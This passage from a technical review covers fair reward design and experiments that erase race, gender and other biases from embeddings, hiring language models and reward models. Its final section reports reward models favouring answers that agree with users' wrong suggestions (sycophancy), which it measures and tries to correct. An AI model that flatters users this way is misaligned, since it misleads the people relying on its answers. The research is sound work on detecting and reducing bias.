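Coordinate deletion doesn't ensure this. In Wen and colleagues' lending model, suppose past discrimination gives a minority applicant α = 3 and β = 1.6, while the same person in the majority would have had β = 1. The applicant's estimated chance of repayment is then 0.65 instead of 0.75. A bank that ignores group and lends only above 0.7 refuses the minority applicant, and with τ = 0.5, the refusal lowers the estimate to 0.59. In the majority, the same person gets the loan and repays it, which raises the estimate to 0.80, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.21.

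Mean-difference removal works under narrower conditions. Group membership must change everyone's features by the same fixed amount, and the transitions must preserve that difference after every action. Each state in one group then has a match in the other, and the symmetry proof from the previous section applies to the matched states. Bian and colleagues assume a similar fixed shift when they estimate counterfactual records. The lending model breaks the second condition because the chance of repayment depends on α/(α + β), which changes when β shifts by a fixed amount.

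### Welfare and the worst-off group

Welfare criteria combine the returns of all the people or groups affected, u₁ to uₙ, into one number to maximise. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, list the first three of these:

- Utilitarian welfare is the sum, u₁ + … + uₙ.
- Rawlsian welfare is the lowest return, min(u₁, …, uₙ).
- Nash welfare is the product, u₁ × … × uₙ.
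- Generalised Gini welfare is w₁u₍₁₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with the returns sorted from lowest to highest and weights that never increase, so worse-off people count for at least as much as better-off ones.

Suppose an organisation has one training place, worth 6 on average to someone in group A and 4 to someone in group B. If it chooses A with probability p, the groups' average returns are 6p and 4(1 − p):

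| Criterion | Best p | Return, group A | Return, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Nash | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Rawlsian | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

With weights that add up to 1, the generalised Gini criterion agrees with the utilitarian one if the weight on the worse-off group is below 0.6, and with the Rawlsian one if it is above 0.6.

If the reward counts only successful trainees, coordinate deletion leaves it unchanged and the organisation always chooses A. Mean-difference removal gives success and failure the same reward, as in the investment example, so p could take any value.

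Maximising the lowest return can also require mixing policies. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, do this for overlapping groups, such as those defined by race, gender and income together. With d yes-or-no characteristics there are 2ᵈ combinations, or 1,024 for ten. Each group's return must reach a minimum, α, over H steps, and the algorithm repeatedly solves an ordinary problem with the reward

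r(s, a) + Σ λ_g · (r(s, a)·g(s) − α/H)

where g(s) is 1 if state s belongs to group g and 0 otherwise. The weight λ_g is positive for groups that fall short. This is nearly the opposite of coordinate deletion, because it adds group membership to the reward in order to help those groups.

Eaton and colleagues point out that maximising the lowest group return has an advantage over equalising returns. If some policy gives every group a return of c, a policy that maximises the lowest return must give every group at least c. Their method also maximises the total return subject to that minimum, so refusing creditworthy majority applicants just to close a gap, as the parity policy did, would not improve its objective.

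Frauen and colleagues show that the Rawlsian criterion can be redundant when the policy may use group membership. If helping one group does not harm the other, an ordinary optimal policy maximises each group's return, and therefore the lower of the two. This condition fails for the training place, because only one person can have it.

### Fairness that depends on history

Alamdari and colleagues give the example of 80,000 vaccine doses divided between two countries. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then the same amount to country B for the next two months. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses, but under the first plan A is 40,000 ahead after two months.

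The framework uses a function U that turns the history so far into a list of how well each person or group has done, such as the doses each has received. A second function, W, scores this list for fairness. Long-term fairness applies W only at the end, periodic fairness applies it at regular intervals, and anytime fairness applies it at every step. Bounded fairness applies it at chosen points, such as after every million doses. The first vaccine plan satisfies long-term equality but not monthly equality.

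A policy that depends only on the current state cannot balance past decisions unless the state records them. If it sends each of four equal shipments to one of two countries at random, the countries receive equal totals only 37.5% of the time. No projection of the reward can fix this if the reward is defined over states that omit past decisions.

Adding a memory of past allocations to the state lets the reward depend on them. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when U takes finitely many values and a finite-state machine can compute it from the history. A running total with no upper limit does not meet this condition, but a process with a fixed end can usually store the totals it needs.

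With such a memory, fairness can be part of the reward. One of their scores for lending is

W = −|loans to group A − loans to group B|

which depends explicitly on group. An engineer who deleted every group-related feature from the reward would also delete this one. COVAX, the international vaccine programme, took past deliveries into account, and its allocation algorithm aimed to have countries progress at the same rate.

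### Whether knowing the attribute would help

In *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2026) judge the fairness of the reward, which they call the utility, instead of the policy. If knowing someone's group would increase the reward, a system that cannot see the group can be rewarded for inferring it from proxies. They propose changing the reward so that knowing the group no longer increases it.

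For a single decision with reward U, a protected attribute z has value of information relative to some other information M if

max E[U] using M and z > max E[U] using M alone

where each maximum is over all policies that use that information. Someone must first choose the essential features, which are those that would be legitimate grounds for the decision even if they turned out to be strongly correlated with the protected attribute. The reward is fair if z has no value of information relative to the essential features. These features need not be known when the decision is made. In hiring a doctor, for example, the essential feature could be the future recovery rate of the doctor's patients.

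Jørgensen et al. develop the doctor example with a reward that combines this recovery rate, M, with prejudiced evaluations by colleagues, N. Only M is essential. In a simplified version, the reward is M + N for hiring someone and 0 for rejecting them. Let z be 1 for minority applicants and −1 for majority applicants. On average M is −0.5z and N is −z, and within each group they are independent.

| Reward | Weights on M, N and z | Expected reward given M and z | Average gap, minority minus majority |
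|---|---|---|---|
| Original, or after coordinate deletion | (1, 1, 0) | M − z | −3 |
| Mean-difference removal | (⅔, ⅓, ⅔) | ⅔M + ⅓z | 0 |
| Corrected for prejudice | (1, 1, 1) | M | −1 |

Coordinate deletion does nothing here because the weight on z is already zero and the prejudice is in N. Mean-difference removal overcorrects because it also offsets the difference in recovery rates that the essential feature was meant to allow. The corrected reward gives z a weight of 1, which cancels the prejudice and leaves a gap of −1 that comes entirely from M. It therefore satisfies value-of-information fairness but not parity.

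Which projection satisfies the fairness criterion depends on which features are considered essential. If every feature left in the reward is essential, coordinate deletion is enough. If none is, and the decision is whether to accept each person, mean-difference removal is enough because it makes the average reward for accepting someone the same in both groups. If only some are essential, both methods can fail, as in the example of the doctors.

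Several rewards can satisfy the criterion. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest choosing the one closest to the original, measured by the average squared difference in reward under the policy that makes this average largest. If M has a variance of 1, the closest fair reward in the doctor example has weights (1.5, 1, 1). The weight on M rises because M is correlated with group, so it partly stands in for the prejudice that the correction removed. Postcode did the same in the earlier regression without group membership. It is therefore questionable to aim for a reward close to a prejudiced one.

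#### When fair decisions need the attribute

A fair reward can still require the decision-maker to use the protected attribute. Suppose a college wants to admit able students, but teachers give minority students lower grades than their ability deserves. A reward based only on ability is fair if ability is the essential feature. To maximise it, the college must add points to minority students' grades. This violates Bian and colleagues' action criterion, which requires students with the same grade to be treated the same.

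It can also violate counterfactual fairness. Suppose each student's grade also includes a random error, which would have been partly different if the student had belonged to the other group. Jørgensen and colleagues show that counterfactual fairness then permits only policies that ignore both grades and group.

In other cases counterfactual fairness is too weak. An employer that values long working hours has a reason to guess which applicants will take parental leave. Future leave does not cause anything in the application, so rejecting people based on this guess is counterfactually fair. The employer's reward fails value-of-information fairness if quality of work is the only essential feature, because knowing who will take leave would still help to maximise the reward.

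A constraint on the policy can produce bad results if it leaves a prejudiced reward in place. In another example, two groups have the same average ability, but ability varies less in one of them, and the college's reward depends only on membership of that group. Under equalised odds, which here requires equal acceptance rates at each level of ability, the best policy for this reward admits people with abilities between about −1.18 and 1.18 and rejects the most able applicants. It does so because people of middling ability are more likely to belong to the favoured group. Coordinate deletion would remove the reward for favouring that group.

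#### Tests on admissions and re-arrest data

Jørgensen and colleagues simulated a university that admits half of 100,000 applicants and wants as many as possible to graduate. Treating graduation as the essential feature would make the original reward fair, but a university that had only test scores and group membership would then require higher scores from minority applicants, because they were less likely to graduate at the same score. The researchers therefore treated the test score as the essential feature and subtracted 0.070 from the reward for each majority student admitted. Minority admissions rose from 11,057 to 13,114. Minority graduates increased by 394, while total graduates fell by 97.

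They also used the Florida re-arrest data, with the seriousness of the charge as the only essential feature. The original reward penalised the squared error of each prediction. The new one also deducted λ times the predicted risk for Black defendants, which lowers the best prediction for each of them by λ/2, but not below zero. With an average λ of 0.27, the average predicted risk for Black defendants fell from 0.56 to 0.44, while for white defendants it stayed at 0.43. These predicted risks are close, probably because the seriousness of the charge explains little of the difference between the groups. The average squared error rose from 0.205 to 0.215, compared with 0.250 for giving everyone the same prediction.

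#### Limits of the criterion

The result depends heavily on which features count as essential. Suppose an employer is hiring for heavy physical work and knows only each applicant's hair length. If strength counts as essential, hiring people with the hair length typical of the stronger sex satisfies the criterion. Jørgensen and colleagues agree that this seems unfair and describe their criterion as necessary but not sufficient. They recommend collecting better data in such cases.

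The investment example raises the same problem. With equal numbers in each group, knowing group membership increases the organisation's average return from 0 to 0.5 per person, so the attribute has value of information if nothing is essential. If success after training is essential, the reward is fair because it depends on nothing else. But the organisation cannot observe success in advance, so it would still use group membership to predict it. Jørgensen and colleagues define the criterion only for single decisions. In a sequence, someone would also have to decide whether it is legitimate to treat groups differently because they respond differently to decisions.

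### Excluded reasons and measured results

An engineer can project a reward before the system has made any decisions, without data on what happens to people afterwards. Mean-difference removal requires group labels, but not records of who repaid a loan or finished a course. The matrix B also specifies exactly which directions the reward may not use, so critics can inspect and dispute it. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) contrasts research on ethical decision-making, which checks whether a system follows rules for acting, with fairness research, which often compares error rates between groups. Projection resembles the first approach because it imposes a rule that certain reasons must not count.

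The case for outcome criteria is that decisions affect people whatever the reasons behind them. Measuring outcomes can reveal unequal claims payments, worsening credit records and late vaccine deliveries that the reward doesn't show. But it requires data or a reliable model of how each group responds to decisions, and someone has to choose which outcomes matter. Some outcome criteria are impossible to satisfy in some settings, and others allow a system to close a gap between groups by making one group worse off.

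An engineer can use projection to remove annotators' prejudice from the reward and a separate constraint to limit differences in outcomes. If the constraint requires group-specific terms in the reward, the engineer must add them after the projection, or the projection may remove them.

In the table below, groups "respond alike" if they have the same transition probabilities. Coordinate deletion removes the group feature itself, and the system does not break ties by group.

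| Criterion | Coordinate deletion | Mean-difference removal |
|---|---|---|
| Equal returns for each group | Only if groups start with the same mix of records and respond alike | No, because equal average scores can give unequal returns |
| Equal acceptance rates at every step | Only if groups start with the same mix of records and respond alike | No, because the groups' scores can have different spreads |
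| Equal acceptance rates at every step among qualified people | Only if records are also equally accurate | No, because qualification rates can differ |
| Never favouring a worse action | Yes, under the new reward with random tie-breaking | Yes, under the new reward with random tie-breaking |
| Same action for the same record | If groups respond alike | No, because it usually leaves a group bonus |
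| Same outcome for the same record | If groups respond alike | No, because responses and treatment can differ |
| Counterfactual fairness over time | Only if group affects no other feature and groups respond alike | Only if group shifts everyone's features equally and transitions preserve the shift |
| Rawlsian, Nash or generalised Gini welfare | No, because the reward can still favour the group that benefits more | No, because it can remove the reward for success |
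| Fairness that depends on history | No, unless the state and reward include past allocations | No, unless the state and reward include past allocations |
| Value-of-information fairness, for one decision | If all remaining features are essential | If no features are essential |

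## Experiments on erasing attributes from a model's internal representations

Researchers can edit a model's internal vectors so that a linear classifier detects almost nothing about race or sex, but a neural network can often still recover both. In hiring experiments, removing race and gender directions from language models sometimes nearly closed the gaps between groups, and in one case it made the model reject every applicant.

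If a reward model's scoring step is linear, projecting the model's internal vectors has the same effect as projecting that step's weights. The experiments below edit word vectors, classifiers and language models rather than reward models, but many use the same operation.

### Removing gender from word vectors

Word embeddings represent each word as a vector. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used differences between the vectors of pairs such as "he" and "she" to find gender directions, then projected those directions out of words that should be neutral. In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that this mostly hid the bias rather than removing it, because the bias could still be recovered from the rest of the vector.

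Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a computer find the directions instead of choosing them by hand. Their method, iterative null-space projection, has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors.
2. Take the classifier's weight vector as the direction to remove.
3. Project every vector at right angles to that direction, which makes the classifier useless.
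4. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat until none beats guessing the most common group.

Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so the rounds combine into a single orthogonal projection. For an attribute with two values, each round removes one dimension.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on GloVe word vectors, using the 7,500 most male-associated and 7,500 most female-associated of 150,000 common words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, no better than chance. A small neural network was still 85.0% accurate.

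They also noticed that an attribute can be undetectable across a whole dataset but detectable within part of it, such as among nurses. So when they used the method for fair classification, they trained each round's classifier on people from a single occupation. This matters for criteria such as equal opportunity, which compare groups only among people with the same outcome.

### What linear erasure guarantees

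In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues replaced the repeated rounds with a formula, in *LEACE*. They proved that three statements about a set of vectors are equivalent:

- Every group has the same average vector.
- The vectors have zero covariance with group membership.
- No linear classifier achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression.

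For an attribute with two values, let δ be the covariance between the vectors and the attribute, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the vectors. If Σ is invertible, the edit multiplies each vector's deviation from the overall average by

P = I − δδᵀΣ⁻¹ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

This edit changes the vectors least, by average squared change, among all linear edits that meet the guarantee. If a linear scoring step follows, the edit has the same effect on rankings as the weights derived earlier to close the gap between groups with the smallest change in scores.

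Mean-difference removal also meets the guarantee, because it makes the group averages equal. It needs to remove only one direction, whereas null-space projection removed 35 from the word vectors. Null-space projection removes the direction of a classifier's weights at each step. This direction usually doesn't match the difference between the group averages, so part of that difference remains and the next classifier can use it.

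The guarantee covers loss but not accuracy. Suppose half of group A has the vector (1, 1) and half has (−1, −1), while group B is split evenly between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the guarantee already holds. But a linear rule that assigns people to A when their two numbers sum to more than 1 is right 75% of the time. Multiplying the two numbers identifies everyone's group, since the product is 1 in A and −1 in B.

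Kleindessner, Donini and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, give a condition under which equalising two groups' averages prevents even non-linear classifiers from telling the groups apart. If the vectors in both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, the groups differ only in their averages. A projection that equalises the averages then makes the two distributions identical.

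### What a neural network can still recover

The internal vectors of real models don't appear to meet this condition. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, repeated the word-vector test with a different non-linear classifier. After null-space projection, it recovered gender 94.4% of the time, compared with 55.0% for a linear classifier. How much of an attribute seems to remain therefore depends on the classifier used to test for it.

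Their own method trains a neural network f to predict the attribute, then moves each vector x to the point where the network is undecided, or close to it:

x − f(x)∇f(x) / |∇f(x)|²

Here ∇f(x) is the direction in which the network's output rises fastest. They then train a new network and repeat. If f is linear, this is ordinary orthogonal projection, but if f is non-linear, the direction of the edit varies between vectors, so no change to a reward's weights could reproduce it. On the word vectors, the method reduced non-linear recovery to 69.9%.

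Iskander and colleagues also tested two classification tasks. The first was identifying people's occupations from their biographies, with gender as the attribute. The second was classifying tweets as positive or negative, with the author's dialect standing in for race. In the table, "gap" is the typical difference between groups in how often the classifier is correct, among cases with the same true label. "Recovery" is a neural network's accuracy at predicting the attribute from the edited vectors.

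| Method | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gap | Biographies: recovery | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Tweets: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 79.9% | 15.6 points | 99.3% | 73.9% | 30.2 points | 75.7% |
| Null-space projection | 75.7% | 13.5 points | 95.8% | 69.6% | 17.6 points | 62.3% |
| Linear adversarial erasure | 79.8% | 13.5 points | 98.6% | 73.0% | 13.5 points | 61.9% |
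| Iskander and colleagues' method | 78.8% | 9.9 points | 69.7% | 72.9% | 9.2 points | 56.5% |

Linear erasure changed decisions on the tweets much more than on the biographies, where a neural network could still identify almost everyone's gender. But how well a network can recover an attribute doesn't fully predict the effect on decisions. On the tweets, the two linear methods left almost the same amount of information about dialect, yet the gaps in decisions differed by 4 points.

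If an engineer erases the attribute immediately before a reward model's linear scoring step, the groups' average scores are equal, even if a neural network could still recover the attribute from leftover information. If non-linear layers come between the edit and the scoring step, they can use that information to recreate a gap.

### Continuous attributes

Most erasure methods assume a few distinct groups, but age is continuous, and data on neighbourhoods often record race as a percentage of residents. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (Störck, Hinder and Hammer, 2026) adapts null-space projection to such attributes. A kernel measures how similar two cases are, as if the computer had first calculated a long list of non-linear features for each. The method uses regression to find the combination of these features that best predicts the attribute,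 removes that combination, and repeats. At each step it updates a table of similarities between cases, so the computer never has to calculate the features.

They compared kernel removal with linear removal on census data from Montana, predicting income with age as the protected attribute. Both methods used the same kind of non-linear model for prediction. Linear removal eventually stopped reducing the link between predicted income and age, even though prediction error kept rising through 200 rounds. Kernel removal also increased the error but continued to weaken the link. These measures show that the predictions changed, but not how well another classifier could recover age from the edited features.

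The results varied by dataset. In predictions of crime rates in American communities, where the attribute was the percentage of Black residents, two rival methods did better on one fairness measure when set to remove the most dependence. In predictions of commuting time, most methods did no better than guessing the average for everyone, even without a fairness adjustment. The kernel method also needs a lot of memory because its table has an entry for every pair of people, which means 10 billion entries for 100,000 people.

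### Keeping information about the task

Removing gender from a model's representations can also remove legitimate information. A language model should represent "waitress" as female without representing "plumber" as male. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, the 2025 paper described earlier, tests whether its method, SPLICE, can remove gender stereotypes while preserving gender that is part of a word's meaning.

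The paper first proves that the choice of projection often makes no difference. If an engineer retrains a linear classifier on the edited vectors, with no penalty on large weights, any two projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions. The choice matters when the weights stay fixed, as they would if an engineer edited an existing reward model without retraining it.

In the main test, Llama language models completed sentences about people in various occupations. Each occupation had one score for how strongly stereotypes link it to men and another for how strongly the word's meaning does. The table shows the factor by which a one-point rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so a value of 1 means no effect.

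| Edit | Llama 2 7B: stereotype | Llama 2 7B: meaning | Llama 3 8B: stereotype | Llama 3 8B: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Orthogonal projection | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three edits changed the models' choice of words and slightly reversed the effect of stereotypes. Orthogonal projection damaged legitimate information about gender the most. SPLICE preserved more of it, but the effect of meaning still rose by half in Llama 2 7B and fell by almost a third in Llama 3 8B. All three edits guarantee only linear erasure, so a non-linear classifier might still recover the stereotype score.

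SPLICE also improved accuracy when the attribute and the task were strongly correlated. In one test, classifiers had to identify professors from their biographies after the researchers had erased gender. The more closely gender and profession were correlated in the training data, the greater SPLICE's advantage was on test data where they were unrelated. The method sometimes fails on a model's middle layers.

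### Projecting race out of admissions and hiring decisions

Hiring experiments on language models follow a method that Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used on employers in the early 2000s. They sent out otherwise identical CVs under different names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites this study and a newer one in which 528 people screened CVs using simulated AI. The participants followed the AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when it was moderately biased, so human review may not correct a model's bias.

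Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, asked two small language models to accept or reject invented university and job applicants whose names suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or white. The researchers searched for a "race subspace", a part of the model's internal vector where a change would affect the decision in the same way as a change of name. They used a subspace with 500 of the vector's 2,048 dimensions in Google's Gemma 2B. In up to 85% of cases, swapping this part between two applicants had the same effect on the decision as swapping their names.

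They tried projecting out the race subspace and, separately, replacing each applicant's component in that subspace with the average over all applicants. Their bias score measures how much the decision on the same application varies with race. It ranges from 0, when the decision doesn't vary, to 50, when the model accepts the application for two races and rejects it for the other two.

| Edit to Gemma 2B | Admissions: bias score | Admissions: accepted | Hiring: bias score | Hiring: accepted |
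|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55% | 8.6 | 64% |
| Average the race component | 5.8 | 60% | 5.3 | 67% |
| Project it out | 2.6 | 63% | 0 | 0% |
| Project out 500 random dimensions | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Projection worked best in admissions, but in hiring it made the model reject everyone, which produced a perfect bias score. Projection likely failed there because it sets the race component to zero, which may be far from any value the later layers normally receive. Averaging keeps the component at a typical value.

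This problem should not arise when a linear scoring step immediately follows the edit, because the two edits then give scores that differ by the same constant for every applicant. Both edits therefore rank applicants identically, although any fixed cut-off would need adjusting. An engineer who projects a reward model's final vector avoids this risk of editing earlier layers.

The race subspace did not transfer reliably to other tasks or prompts. When Nguyen and Tan used the admissions subspace for hiring, averaging reduced the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7, but projecting out random dimensions also reduced it, to 4.0. Averaging made the model reject almost everyone when the admissions profiles were bulleted lists instead of sentences. Projection increased the bias score from 22.3 to 28.9 when the profiles stated race explicitly. In the other model, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, averaging reduced the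 bias in admissions by 32%, but neither edit worked in hiring.

### Removing race and gender from CV screening

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, got better results with larger models. They changed the names and pronouns on real information technology CVs and told the models not to discriminate. In simple tests, four open models showed race gaps of less than 2 percentage points. When they added a real company's name, location and a description of its culture, gaps appeared in all four models, reaching 11 points in Mistral Small 24B. The gaps favoured Black and female candidates.

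To find the directions to remove, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of machine-written scenarios. At each layer they took the difference between two groups' average vectors, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length one. For each direction u, they then replaced every vector v with

v − (v·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average values along u. Ordinary projection would use b = 0. That simpler edit worked on Mistral and Gemma-2 in early tests but severely impaired the Gemma-3 models, so the researchers used the midpoint.

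The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all of them. It also worked when a college was the only clue to race. Before the edit, models favoured members of alumni groups from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Editing with directions estimated from other text removed most of this preference. The edit therefore reduced the effect of at least one proxy for race that deleting names from CVs would have left in place.

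The cost varied between models. The table shows scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

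Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias. That cannot fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate. Closing an 11-point race gap entirely by accepting more white candidates would raise the average by 5.5 points, and closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would add another 5.5. The edit must also have made the model accept more candidates in general.

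The experiment measured decisions and aimed to make them neutral, not to remove every trace of race and gender from the model. The edit also does not guarantee linear erasure. Dividing by the standard deviations usually makes u point in a different direction from the difference between the group averages, so a linear classifier may still detect part of that difference.

Readers of *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, a summary of the study on the forum LessWrong, raised two further limits. One asked whether retraining the models on the same scenarios would have worked as well. One of the researchers replied that they had not tried it and doubted it would help, because the models already showed no bias on those scenarios. Another reader pointed out that the prompts hardly described the job. The researcher called this a fair point and explained that most of the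 CVs would not have suited any one specific job.

### Later hiring audits

Later audits also find that recent models tend to favour groups that employers have historically disadvantaged, though by smaller margins. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications. Every model released since 2024 either showed no significant race gap or favoured Black applicants, by 3 percentage points at most. Projection does not require knowing which group a model favours, whereas an engineer who assumed the bias ran against minorities and added a bonus to offset it would widen these gaps.

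Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, trace the pattern to the training that teaches a model human norms and preferences after its initial training on text. Across 177 occupations, models with this later training chose women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than white candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability, when the candidates were otherwise identical. In ten pairs of models that differed only in the later training, it made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disability. Removing only the race and gender directions could leave the disability penalty in place.

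The models also gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same general skills. Mean-difference removal can miss this kind of bias. Let z be 1 for one group and −1 for the other, and let s be a skill score that averages zero in both. The product z·s also averages zero in both groups, so removing the difference between the group averages does not remove it. But a reward with a positive weight on z·s gives skilled members of the first group a higher score than equally skilled members of the second.

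A model can also represent groups differently while hiring them at equal rates. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies a direction in models' internal vectors that represents expertise, and shows that moving the vectors along it changes hiring decisions. Candidates' positions along this direction differed by race and gender even where hiring rates did not clearly differ. Changing the prompt or the hiring threshold could turn such a difference into unequal decisions, much as company details did in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

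## Experiments on projecting biases out of reward models

Projecting a single direction out of a reward model's final vector sharply reduced biases about length and expressed uncertainty, with little loss of general accuracy, but it failed to correct a bias toward excessive agreement with users. None of these experiments tested biases about race or sex. Training a language model on a reward with one bias removed can strengthen a different bias, which is not reliably detectable from scores on a fixed test set.

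### Removing a preference for length

Fein and colleagues applied the mean-difference removal described earlier to five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in which Demir and colleagues found race and gender gaps. The fourth comes from the research institute AllenAI, and the fifth is an older, much weaker model built on DeBERTa.

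If the scoring step is linear with weights w, removing a direction p from h, the final vector at the answer's last token, changes the score from w·h to

w·h − (w·p)(p·h)

Projecting out the direction p changes an answer's score only if the answer has a component along p and the scoring step gives p some weight. The projection guarantees equal average scores only on the examples used to compute p, so the experiments tested it on other answers.

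To study length bias, the researchers used school maths problems, because a solution can be longer without being less correct. Each problem had a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A model with no length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

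| Reward model | Concise correct preferred: before | Concise correct preferred: after | Padded correct preferred: before | Padded correct preferred: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

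DeBERTa did well on padded solutions only because it favoured long answers. Without that preference, it did no better than guessing. The four newer models were biased against long answers, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data that developers had curated to discourage verbosity. The same edit worked against both biases, although the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

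### Uncertainty and position

To test the effect of expressing uncertainty, the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. Before the edit, adding this to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. After it, the loss was less than 2 points for every model.

A good reward model should still prefer a direct answer to a hedged one when the answer is correct, and the hedged one when the answer is wrong. On the general knowledge test MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B originally preferred the direct version of the correct answer almost every time, whether or not it could tell that answer from a wrong one. After the edit, it preferred the direct version 65% of the time when it could tell them apart and 34% when it could not. The edit made the model's preference depend on this ability, but also made it favour unnecessary hedging in about a third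 of the cases where it could tell the answers apart.

The strength of the projection mattered most in a test of stated confidence. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer and checked whether the label each model scored highest matched how well the model could identify that answer. Full projection raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Half-strength projection left the Llama model's correlation unchanged. The confidence directions in that model evidently carried useful information as well as bias.

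Results for position bias were mixed. The researchers moved the correct option between positions A, B, C and D in multiple-choice maths questions. After projection, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. It fell only from 17.2 to 16.0 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and did not fall in Skywork-Llama-8B.

### Effects on general accuracy and on choosing answers

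RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can pick the better answer across many kinds of task. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when the researchers removed all the directions together. They also tested statistically whether any loss was smaller than 5 points. That is a generous margin, since about 5 points separated the top five models on the leaderboard, but no model lost more than 2.3 points.

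On this broader data, projecting out the length direction reduced DeBERTa's correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07, but increased AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues regard the increase as a correction to a model that penalises length too much. However, longer answers already tended to score higher on this dataset, so a projection that removes a length penalty on maths problems can strengthen a preference for longer answers elsewhere.

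They also tested best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. With 64 answers to each maths problem, the edit increased average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points.

For open-ended instructions, the researchers estimated a new length direction from the longest and shortest answers to similar prompts. In an automated comparison that adjusts for length, the answers chosen by four of the five edited models beat those chosen by the originals, with win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%. The edit made AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices worse, with a win rate of 46.2%.

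### Biases that resisted projection

Reward models often favour answers that agree with the user, a bias known as sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model could otherwise get right, the five models preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

Projection made models less likely to give in to wrong suggestions in some cases, but it also made them less likely to benefit from correct ones. On one set of reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B gave in to wrong suggestions 36.5% of the time before the edit and 16.0% afterwards. Correct suggestions had helped it on 57.0% of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, but after the edit they helped on only 16.8%. The removed direction represented agreement in general, so removing it reduced both good and bad agreement.

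Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depend on whether an answer resembles the writing of particular language models. They classify this style bias as resistant too, partly because linear classifiers detected it less reliably than length or uncertainty. That evidence is weaker than the evidence on sycophancy. In four of the five models, removing one direction reduced the classifier's performance almost to chance, much as it did for position, which they classify as treatable.

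They expect fairness, too, to be hard to achieve with a linear edit, because unwanted features are often correlated with quality and with one another. Earlier results are mixed. Karvonen and Marks greatly reduced race and gender gaps in hiring with linear edits, but Elle found dialect preferences that reverse between types of problem.

### How removing one bias can strengthen another

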